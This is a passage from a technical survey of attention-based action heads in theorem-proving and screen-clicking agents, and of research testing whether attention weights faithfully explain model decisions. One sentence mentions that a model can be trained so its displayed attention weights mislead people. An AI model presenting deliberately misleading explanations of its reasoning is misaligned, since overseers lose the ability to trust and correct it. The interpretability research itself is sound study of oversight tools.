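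TRAIL learns from scratch. Only steps that belong to the final proof earn a reward, and faster proofs earn larger rewards. All other steps, including every step of a failed attempt, earn zero. Crouse and colleagues use the policy gradient loss with an entropy bonus, and they sample at a higher temperature early in each attempt to explore.

Because no reward is negative, a failed attempt adds nothing to the policy gradient term. Training raises the probability of steps that led to proofs, and useless steps lose probability only because other steps gain it. Crouse and colleagues also reuse examples that older versions of the policy produced in earlier rounds of training. The updates therefore only approximate a true policy gradient and resemble imitation of the system's own successes.

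They tested TRAIL on two sets of problems from a library of formal mathematics. The numbers are problems solved, in the best of ten rounds of training:

| System | M2k (2,003 problems) | MPTP2078 (2,078 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| plCop, the best earlier reinforcement-learning prover | 1,359 | 782 |
| Beagle, with its usual hand-written strategy | 1,543 | 742 |
| TRAIL | 1,561 | 910 |
| E, a leading conventional prover | 1,922 | 998 |

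The comparison with Beagle is the most informative, because TRAIL uses Beagle to carry out the inferences it selects. TRAIL solved 23% more problems than Beagle's own strategy on MPTP2078 and about 1% more on M2k. For these results, TRAIL trained and tested on the same problems, as earlier work had done. When it trained on one set and was tested on the other, it solved 1,510 problems in M2k and 812 in MPTP2078, so most of what it learned carried over.

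In one ablation, Crouse and colleagues replaced every processed clause with the same vector for the statement to be proved, which made all the columns in the table of scores identical and reduced it to a single query. TRAIL then solved 854 problems in MPTP2078 instead of 910, and the same number as before in M2k, so matching inferences against the processed clauses helped only on MPTP2078. The ablation does not compare attention with another scoring rule, but TRAIL does show that reward can train a pointer-style head on a list that keeps changing.

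### Pointing at a patch of the screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and using the mouse. Given an instruction such as "check the shopping cart", the agent has to find the right place to click, which is called grounding. Many are language models that can also read images, and they write the click's coordinates as text, digit by digit.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Actor*, see several problems with having a model write click coordinates as text. Training usually rewards the text for one exact point, even though a click anywhere on the button would work. The network also processes the image in patches, often a few dozen pixels wide, so it has to produce precise coordinates from coarse visual information.

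GUI-Actor writes a click command as usual but puts a special action token where the coordinates would go. The token's final vector becomes the query. An extra attention layer shares information among the screenshot's patches, which then supply the keys. A scaled dot product and a softmax give each patch a weight, and the agent clicks the patch with the highest weight.

Wu and colleagues trained the head with labelled boxes around the correct targets. If a box touches four patches, each of them gets a target weight of 0.25 and all others get zero. The training data came from about a million screenshots. To test the output format, they also trained a model to write coordinates, using the same data and underlying model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The table gives the percentage of clicks that landed inside the correct box.

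| Output | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of a point | 85.1 | 87.0 | 15.6 |
| Coordinates of a box | 84.4 | 84.4 | 13.8 |
| Attention over patches | 88.3 | 89.5 | 40.7 |

The patch head has a large advantage on ScreenSpot-Pro, which contains high-resolution screenshots of professional software with small, crowded controls. But UI-TARS-7B, which has the same underlying model and writes coordinates, reached 35.7% with much more training data. Writing coordinates can therefore work well on these screens if the model is trained on enough examples.

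An optional second model, the verifier, can check up to 20 of the most heavily weighted patches and accept the first one that looks right. This raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score from 40.7% to 44.2%. When the verifier is used, the patch weights determine only which candidates it checks first, so they are no longer the whole policy for the click.

An agent that clicks more accurately can still fail to complete tasks. With GPT-4o planning the steps, GUI-Actor completed 12.2% of 49 Windows tasks, compared with 4.0% for the version that writes a point's coordinates, a difference of about four tasks.

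### Using attention the model already has

A language model that reads images already computes attention from the words of an instruction to the patches of a screenshot, and these weights often point roughly to the right place. *GUI-AIMA* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025) trains them to do so reliably, without adding a new head.

It adds an anchor token after the screenshot and the instruction. In every layer, each attention head gives this token a set of weights over the patches. GUI-AIMA averages these sets, counting some heads more than others, and the result is a map of where to click:

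a(patch) = Σ w(head) · α(head, patch)

GUI-AIMA computes the head weights w from the instruction. It finds the word or word fragment whose internal vectors are most similar to those of the patches, then gives more weight to the heads in which that word attends most to the image. The word doesn't have to name the target, because it is used only to identify the heads that connect language with vision.

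Each α still mixes value vectors inside its own layer, as in ordinary attention, but the average of all these weights also determines the click. No single attention head is the policy, because a patch can have the highest average weight without ranking first in any head.

Zhou and colleagues compared the designs by training each on 45,000 examples, using the same 3-billion-parameter model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Actor scored 36.0%, while GUI-AIMA scored 40.2% with all heads weighted equally and 42.1% with selected heads. Giving more weight to patches near the centre of the target box raised the 42.1% to 43.4%. The small data set may put GUI-Actor at a disadvantage, because it has new layers that must be trained from scratch. With 509,000 examples, GUI-AIMA reached 53.8%.

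### Placing the click within a patch

A click at the centre of the right patch can still miss a small icon. Zhou and colleagues found that 158 of the misses on ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 examples, would have been hits if every target box were one patch larger in each dimension. To address this, they crop the screenshot around the first prediction, enlarge the crop and run the model again. This raised GUI-AIMA's score from 53.8% to 61.5%.

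*GUI-JEV* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) refines the click without processing the screen a second time. An attention head selects a patch, then a second layer divides the patch into an 8 × 8 grid and chooses one cell. If the screen is 40 patches wide, the centre of the patch in column 10 (counting from zero) lies 26.25% of the way across. Choosing a cell in the seventh of the grid's eight columns moves the click to 27.03%.

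A fixed layer with 64 outputs is enough for the second step because the positions of the cells never change, unlike the contents of a patch.

GUI-JEV produces up to four actions from one screenshot in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. It scored 79.95% on ScreenSpot-Pro and took 0.49 seconds per example, while the unmodified model it builds on scored 67.40% and took 8.98 seconds. The new output layers cannot explain the whole gain in accuracy, because GUI-JEV scored only 57.24% after the first stage of training, on about 2 million grounding examples. It overtook the original model, with the same output layers, once demonstrations of complete tasks were added to its training. Dong and colleagues do not report a test without the 8 × 8 grid.

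In *Seg2Click*, Wang and Huang (2026) replace attention weights in the final choice with a network that predicts, for every pixel, whether a click there would carry out the instruction. A fixed rule then finds the largest connected area of "yes" pixels and clicks at its centre. The pixels' probabilities do not have to sum to one, so a large button can have a high probability at every pixel, whereas a softmax has to divide its total among the button's patches.

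Their comparison also casts doubt on the advantage of patch attention. Using a newer and much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, they trained all three kinds of output on the same grounding data:

| Output | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 86.5 | 88.9 | 42.8 |
| GUI-Actor | 87.3 | 89.5 | 39.4 |
| Seg2Click | 87.4 | 89.9 | 44.3 |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, plain coordinates now beat GUI-Actor by 3.4 points, whereas Wu and colleagues had found them 25 points behind. A change in the underlying model may explain much of this reversal. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 1.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro before any further training, so it had to learn to write accurate coordinates almost from scratch. GUI-JEV's unmodified model scored 67.40%, which suggests that newer models already have this skill. Wang and Huang also used their own reproduction of GUI-Actor and may not have found its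 best settings. The case for attention over patches is therefore weaker than it appeared from the 2025 results, at least for models that already handle coordinates well.

### Labels and rewards for clicks

GUI-Actor, GUI-AIMA, GUI-JEV and Seg2Click all learned from labelled targets or demonstrations. The last stage of GUI-JEV's training mixed examples from the earlier stages with about 100,000 new ones, taken from demonstrations that completed the task and did so again on a fresh desktop. GUI-JEV used success to select these demonstrations, but not to scale the updates as a reward would. The four systems show how to represent a click, but they provide little evidence about how such a head would learn from trial and error.

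Training with a reward would change the patch weights differently from training with GUI-Actor's labels. Suppose a button covers two patches with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a third patch with probability 0.6 covers the rest of the screen. GUI-Actor's labels assign 0.5 to each of the button's patches. A reward of 1 for any click on the button produces the average policy gradient in the last column.

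| Patch | Probability | Push from labels | Average push from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button, left half | 0.3 | +0.20 | +0.18 |
| Button, right half | 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.06 |
| Rest of the screen | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.24 |

Training on labels pushes hardest on the weaker half of the button, until the two halves have equal weight. The weights then show the button's extent, so a weight of 0.5 on each half does not mean that the network is unsure where to click. Training on reward favours the half that is already ahead, because both are equally good places to click and the agent samples that half more often. Nearly all the weight could end up on one half.

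Learning from reward is also slow at first. If a button covers 4 of 1,200 patches, an untrained agent that clicks at random hits it on average once in 300 attempts, while a label corrects the scores of all the patches at once. Reward becomes much more informative once the agent usually clicks in roughly the right place.

Reinforcement learning is already common for models that write coordinates. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, one such model, InfiGUI-G1-7B, scored 51.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, close to GUI-AIMA's 53.8% without zooming, though the two models differed in training data and size. Another screen model, GroundNext-3B, scored 58.2% on the UI-Vision benchmark after supervised training and 62.1% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could also train a patch head, since a policy gradient needs only the log-probability of the sampled patch, which the softmax provides.

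## When attention weights explain a decision: definitions and tests on text models

In an attention action head, the attention weights are exactly the probabilities that the agent will choose each option. They don't establish which inputs produced the scores, as the earlier example of the predator with 4% of the weight showed. Whether the weights explain a decision therefore depends on which of these someone wants to know.

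For internal attention, only the question about inputs arises. Researchers have studied this question most closely in text classifiers, where they can easily delete a word and run the program again.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. For example, if a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and gives plausible but unfaithful reasons, a judge may rely on considerations that had no part in the prediction.

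An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible and so make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the prediction. Human opinion therefore can't measure faithfulness. A heat map that covers the objects a good human player would watch is plausible, but only a test can show whether those objects influenced the agent's choice.

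Using a heat map as an explanation assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. If so, deleting the highlighted parts should change the decision, and deleting the rest should not. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, which fails whenever the effect of one input depends on another. They also argue against labeling a method simply faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation simplifies the model and some input will always expose a mismatch between the two. Asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input is more useful.

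Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn the idea into two conditions that a researcher can check. Both refer to a chosen set of interventions, such as deleting a word:

- **Agreement:** the explanation's scores predict how much each intervention changes the output, within a set tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered the kind of altered input or internal state that the intervention creates.

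If Δz is the observed change in a logit and Δẑ is the change that the explanation predicts, agreement requires

|Δz − Δẑ| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the tolerance. If an explanation predicts that deleting a word will lower a logit by 2.0 and the logit falls by 1.7, the two agree at a tolerance of 0.5 but not at 0.1.

The same attention weights can pass a test that uses one intervention and fail a test that uses another. An action head's weights predict exactly what happens when a program masks an option at the output, but not what happens when it removes the corresponding object from the encoder's input. An agent trained with masks has also seen masked options during training.

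### Deleting inputs that the model expects

A removal test deletes or alters an input or a weight and measures how the decision changes. The result can be misleading if the altered input is unlike anything in training, because part of the change may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. Madsen and colleagues raise this problem for common replacements such as zero vectors, random words and arbitrary masks.

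Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a film review is negative, and its confidence falls to 60% when a researcher replaces the word "dull" with a vector of zeros. If replacing "the" the same way lowers the confidence to 65%, most of the fall has little to do with the meaning of "dull". Comparing the two replacements helps, but the network may also react differently depending on where the gap is.

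Deleting part of an input is safer when the result is still an ordinary input. Removing a city from a routing problem leaves an ordinary map with one fewer city, but blacking out part of a game screen may create an image the game could never produce.

Madsen and colleagues address the problem by training their language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in randomly hidden words. Because hidden words are then familiar inputs, hiding one more is a valid intervention. An explanation's scores must still predict what happens when a word is hidden.

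Computing gradients doesn't require deleting words, since gradients measure the effect of a very small change in the input. But the effect of a small change may not predict the effect of a large one. If the output is already close to its maximum, slightly weakening a decisive word will hardly affect it, while deleting the word may reverse the decision.

### Different weights, same prediction

In 2019 researchers publicly disputed whether attention could serve as an explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks on several tasks, including classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital records. A recurrent network processed each text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer combined these vectors, and a final layer made the prediction.

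Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. They ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one by gradient and one by how much deleting each word changed the prediction. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

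On long film reviews from IMDb, the average τ was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. On posts about hockey or baseball, it was only about 0.1 with either. Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is close to arbitrary, which lowers τ. But this can't fully explain the low values, because it should also lower τ between gradients and deletion, and those two usually agreed much better.

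They also argued that different weights should produce a different prediction. To test this, they shuffled the weights among the words, and then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network gave the review a 1% probability of being positive with either set. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset, including texts where one word had most of the original weight.

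Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain how this can happen. Because the final layer is linear, the logit of the prediction is a weighted average of the logits that the word vectors would produce separately:

z = Σ α(i) z(i)

If the recurrent network has spread the verdict to every word's vector, the logits computed from each vector are nearly equal, so the weights have little effect on the decision. The table compares such a text with one in which only the first word's vector carries the verdict. In both, the weights change from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

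| Separate logits of the three words | Probability with the first weights | Probability with the second weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 2.9, 3.1 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| 3.7, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.953 | 0.634 |

Tutek and Šnajder found that, in an ordinary network trained on short film-review sentences, a single word's vector gave the predicted class an average probability of about 0.71. Many words that seemed neutral to a reader had vectors that already favoured that class. Alternative weights therefore do not necessarily reveal an alternative reason for the prediction, and may show only that the recurrent network had largely determined it before the attention layer.

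### Erasing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They checked only whether the weights ranked the encoder's vectors by their importance to the layers that followed, ignoring how the encoder had produced those vectors. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and ran the final layer again. Without the rescaling, the mixture would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, which would have raised doubts about the test's validity.

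Their classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. In the main version, the last attention layer assigned weights to sentences. They compared erasing the highest-weighted sentence with erasing a random one:

- In 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, only erasing the highest-weighted sentence changed the predicted class.
- In 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed it.

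The highest-weighted sentence usually affected the output probabilities more than the random one did. When it didn't, the two sentences' weights tended to be close. This modestly supports reading the weights as importance, but even large differences in weight often came with very small differences in effect.

One reason is redundancy. If two sentences each show that a question is about sport, deleting either one leaves the class unchanged, but deleting both may change it. A test that removes one item at a time would therefore show no effect for either sentence.

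Serrano and Smith therefore erased items from the top of a ranking downwards until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the number of texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention ranking did. When the attention layer covered words instead of sentences, they often had to remove a large share of the words, many with tiny weights, before the class changed.

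### Training a network with different weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations that Jain and Wallace had found, but not the conclusion they drew from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights of a trained network by hand, separately for each text. A trained network computes all its weights with one set of parameters, and perhaps no such network would produce those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

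Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all by setting all the weights in a text to be equal. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. With equal weights, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital records of diabetes. If equal weights work as well as learned ones, it is not surprising that other weights do too, so they dropped the news articles and the sports posts.

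For the remaining four datasets, they trained complete networks to copy the original's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible, and succeeded on all four. For IMDb reviews, one such network had an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.014 on average. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights was 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. A trained network can therefore have very different attention weights and still make almost the same predictions, although changing the weights by hand had made this seem easier to achieve than it is.

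In a further test, Wiegreffe and Pinter examined whether the weights were useful outside the original network. They trained a simple network that processed each word separately and then combined the results using weights from elsewhere. The table gives this network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
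| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. The alternative weights were much less useful, except on anaemia. The diabetes comparison is not entirely fair, because the F1 of the network that supplied the alternative weights had fallen to 0.690.

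This test does not establish faithfulness, because a weight can help a second network find the important words even if the first network based its prediction on something else. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against treating attention as the one true account of how a model links inputs to predictions. The two camps disagree mainly about whether an explanation has to be the only one that fits. The conditions of agreement and validity avoid that dispute because they concern whether the weights predict what an intervention will do.

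It is also possible to train a model so that its displayed weights mislead people, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes.

### Weights and value vectors

An attention layer multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a very short vector adds little. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of the product. An item with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.4, while an item with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8.

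They applied this measure to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Many of BERT's attention heads put large weights on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. The separator's vectors were short, and they tended to be shorter where its weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. This fits an earlier finding that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions.

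BERT also gave very common words shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. The shorter vectors reduced the contribution of words like "the", which a map of attention weights would not show.

Length is still not the same as the effect of removal, because the direction of the vector matters too. Let o be the layer's output, the weighted average of the value vectors. If item i disappears and the other weights are rescaled to sum to one, the output becomes (o − α(i)v(i)) / (1 − α(i)). The change is therefore

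o′ − o = α(i) / (1 − α(i)) · (o − v(i))

An item matters if it has a large weight and its value vector differs from the average in a direction that the later layers use. The table shows three items with one-entry value vectors. The output is 1.6.

| Weight | Value vector | Weight times length | Change in the output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | −0.60 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | −1.03 |
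| 0.1 | −8 | 0.8 | +1.07 |

The third item has the smallest weight and the smallest product, but removing it changes the output most. The first item has six times the third's weight, but removing it changes the output least because its value is close to the average.

### Attention sinks

Language models often give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer.

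The usual explanation starts from the softmax. The weights have to sum to one, so an attention head with nothing useful to read must still put its weight somewhere. If it puts the weight on a token with a very short value vector, it adds almost nothing to the next layer. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives the reason as a bound. The length of the output is at most the weighted average of the lengths of the value vectors:

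‖o‖ ≤ Σ α(i) ‖v(i)‖

If 90% of the attention weight is on a value vector of length 0.01 and the rest is on value vectors of length 1, the output can't be longer than 0.109. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sink tokens have small value vectors in several language models and an image model. A sink is thus rather like the "hold" option in an action head, except that the weight on "hold" is the probability of a real action.

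A large weight on a sink is poor evidence that the word there matters. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) cites research that found sinks even in sequences of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the weight on the first token jumps at around the second layer, where that token's internal vector also becomes unusually long.

Different ways of removing a sink can give opposite results. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero. Setting its value vector to zero changes nothing. Deleting the token and rescaling the other weights multiplies the output by ten, because each remaining weight grows tenfold. The sink contributes almost no content, but its weight affects how much the other tokens contribute. This would help explain why models that process a continuous stream of text break down if the program discards the first few tokens.

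*BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis arguing that sinks carry information about the whole input and affect what the model writes. If so, a researcher who leaves the first token out of an attention map could miss information that affects the output.

### When weights predicted removal effects

Some classifiers in the 2019 experiments had simpler encoders, and their attention weights explained decisions better. For example, Jain and Wallace included a network that computed each word's vector from that word alone. The table gives the average τ between attention weights and gradients.

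| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Each word encoded separately |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Anaemia records | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Agreement with the effects of deleting words improved by a similar amount, about 0.375 on average. Serrano and Smith saw the same pattern when they left out the encoder. The predicted class changed after far fewer removals, and the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. An encoder that mixed only neighbouring words gave results in between. The weights predicted removal effects better when each vector contained less information from other words.

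Attention weights also worked better as explanations when a few words decided the answer. In the diabetes records, certain terms are strong evidence of the disease. For patients whom the network classified as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same result. Such weights were easy to find for the other patients, whose records had no comparable evidence.

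Tutek and Šnajder tried to restore the link between vectors and words in recurrent networks. During training, they penalised the distance between a word's vector before the encoder and its vector after it. Shuffling the attention weights then lowered the F1 score on IMDb reviews by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 points without the penalty. With unshuffled weights, the penalty lowered the F1 score only from 88.3 to 87.1. The predictions depended more on the weights after this training, but this does not prove that the highest weight marks the most important word.

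Depth had the opposite effect. In a preliminary test with three recurrent layers and no penalty, shuffling lowered performance by only 1.4 points. An attention action head on top of several mixing layers, such as the one Kool and colleagues used for routing, is closer to this case than to the network that encodes each word separately.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

Large language models have dozens of layers with many attention heads in each, so a token's vector soon contains information about much of the text before it. A plain average of the attention weights over all layers and heads predicts the effects of removing text quite well for some models and badly for others. This partly supports what the classifier results suggest, which is that attention weights in large language models should be poor guides.

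Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a way to make better use of the same weights. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head a learned coefficient θ and scores a piece of text i as

score(i) = Σ θ(head) · α(head, i)

To learn the coefficients, they ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, hiding about half of the text at random each time. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the total score of the visible text tracked the probability of the model's original response. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once for each model. Afterwards, scoring the text behind a new response takes less than half the time of a single run.

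AT2 predicted removal effects about as well as methods that run many removals for every new response, and better than gradients. This held even for Phi-3.5-Mini, where the plain average did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned for the specific task. AT2 improves on the plain average by ignoring unhelpful heads. When Phi-3.5-Mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head attended mostly to the three field-goal distances in the text, while two others attended mostly to apparently unrelated words.

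Giving the models only the passages that AT2 scored highest also improved their answers to questions that required combining two passages found among many irrelevant ones.

AT2 meets the condition of agreement fairly well because Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it to do so. Its validity is less certain because ordinary language models do not learn from texts with half the words hidden, so some of the effects that AT2 predicts may be reactions to the gaps.

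*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images. It learns to use the average attention weights on an image region, one per head, to predict the effect of hiding that region. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads has 1,152 of these weights for each region. The training examples include only cases where the model answered correctly, so the predictions could be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

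Even if attention weights predict the effect of removing a word, increasing the attention on that word may not make it more influential. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in small language models. The strongest bonus raised the attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. Two models showed no change in behaviour, a third improved at some distances and got worse at others, and a fourth showed some harm in a preliminary test.

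When Dangal and Shakya replaced the prepositions before a target word with line breaks, the probability that the model OPT-1.3B gave the target fell by 0.088 on average. At 16 of the 21 distances they tested, replacing prepositions lowered the probability more than replacing the same number of content words. The estimates varied by up to a factor of two between runs, and a line break may carry a meaning of its own.

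The test that adds attention also has limits. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five places back, not at the longer distances where they measured most of the effects on behaviour. They also gave every head the same bonus, but AT2's results suggest only some heads matter for a given task.

Two models can also have similar attention but respond differently to the same deletion. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether an open model can stand in for a closed one in explanations. On yes-or-no questions, the median agreement between pairs of models on the effects of removing text was 0.451 for whole sentences but 0.168 for single words. Agreement between their attention scores hardly changed, so it did not reveal this drop.

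Other methods also have difficulty with single words. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that, in tests on two recent language models, the method's scores tracked removal effects less closely when the comparison included every token. The suspected reason is that most tokens have scores near zero, so noise largely determines their order. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged the same weakness in their own measure. A method can correctly identify the few words that matter and still show a low correlation over the whole text.

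## What tests on trained agents show about their attention

An agent makes many decisions in a row, so a test on its attention can measure either the next action or the reward over a whole episode, and the results can differ. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driving agent that can avoid an oncoming car by moving left by either 0.12 or 0.15. A method that tries to reproduce the exact action may highlight parts of the image that affect only this harmless difference, so they prefer to measure reward. But an input can change a decision without affecting reward, for example by determining which of two equally short routes the agent takes. Measuring reward is therefore better for finding out what the agent needs to do its task well, but a particular choice is better explained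 by measuring actions.

### Removing the smallest weights

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an Atari agent that receives all visual information through attention. One network turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 positions. A second, recurrent network forms four queries from its own state and uses them to attend to these 540 positions. A separate output layer chooses the action, so the attention weights are internal attention.

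Mott and colleagues displayed the weights as bright areas on the screen. These areas usually covered the player, the enemies and, in games such as Ms. Pac-Man, the paths ahead. To check that the agent relied on the bright areas, they set every weight below a chosen fraction of the largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest. They saw no loss in score in four games for fractions up to 0.1. The table gives the scores at 0.1 as a percentage of the normal score, each averaged over 15 runs.

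| Game | Score with small weights removed |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

The margins are too wide to rule out a loss of 10% in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man, but the agent clearly relied little on the small weights. This could be a strong result, because small weights can add up. If one position has a weight of 0.02 and the other 539 share the rest equally, each of the others has about 0.0018, and the test removes 98% of the total. Some of the agent's attention maps were in fact spread widely, but others were sharply peaked.

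The test does not show that every bright area mattered, because Mott and colleagues did not remove the large weights one area at a time. A bright position may also not represent the pixels beneath it, because the first network has a recurrent layer that passes information between neighbouring positions at every frame.

In another test, they pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest picture, at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached it and fired. Since the fish was not part of the game, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. The fish therefore caused both the attention and the behaviour. But this was a single example, and zeroing the attention weights on the fish would have tested more directly whether the agent needed those weights.

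Mott and colleagues also blurred small areas of the screen one at a time. In Ms. Pac-Man, one attention map resembled the areas where blurring changed the policy, and another resembled the areas where it changed the agent's estimate of the state's value. The resemblance supports the maps, but it was judged only by eye.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

People often go further and make claims about what an agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 such claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that seem to influence an agent's actions. Only three of the claims were tested with an experiment, and none of the nine claims based on attention maps were.

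Their own experiments used an agent without attention, and maps made by computing gradients, blurring the image or hiding objects. They changed the game's state and let the game render the new image, which avoids the unnatural images that blurring and masking produce.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a gap, or tunnel, in the wall, and the maps often highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole wall sideways, which should have moved the highlight with it. Instead, the highlight weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. This counts against reading the highlight as a sign that the agent recognises tunnels. It doesn't settle whether the agent aims at them, because the experiment measured only the map, not the agent's play.

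When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer to or further from the player in Amidar, a maze game, they found almost no correlation between distance and saliency (between −0.06 and 0.04). Before this test, enemies had seemed more salient when they were near the player.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by holding it constant or resetting it to zero at intervals. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, mostly because the agent died earlier, but the saliency of the score changed over time in almost the same way in each case. The maps correctly indicated that the score affected the agent, but they did not predict how much a particular change would reduce its reward.

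### What decides a move in Leela

Leela Chess Zero, the chess program with the from-to attention head, scores a move using only the final vectors of the move's starting and destination squares. Information from the rest of the board can affect the score only if the encoder has already moved it into one of those two vectors. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) traced how this happens in a network with 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer, used without search.

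In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network does not use the final vector of h4 to score the knight move. But if the network has found the checkmate, information about h4 should affect that score.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the puzzle's best move was no longer good. They then ran it on the original puzzle again, replacing one square's vector at one layer with the same square's vector from the altered position. They measured how much this lowered the log-odds of the best move.

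The important square changed with depth. In early layers it was the square that differed between the two positions, in middle layers it was the destination of the player's follow-up move (h4 in the example), and in late layers it was the destination of the current move. Patching the follow-up square at layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, compared with 0.55 for whichever of the remaining squares had the largest effect in each puzzle.

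A fall of 1.88 in log odds lowers a probability of 50% to 13%, but it lowers 99% only to 94%. The test therefore shows that the network uses information on the follow-up square, but not that the square always determines which move gets the highest probability.

### One attention weight among 1.5 million

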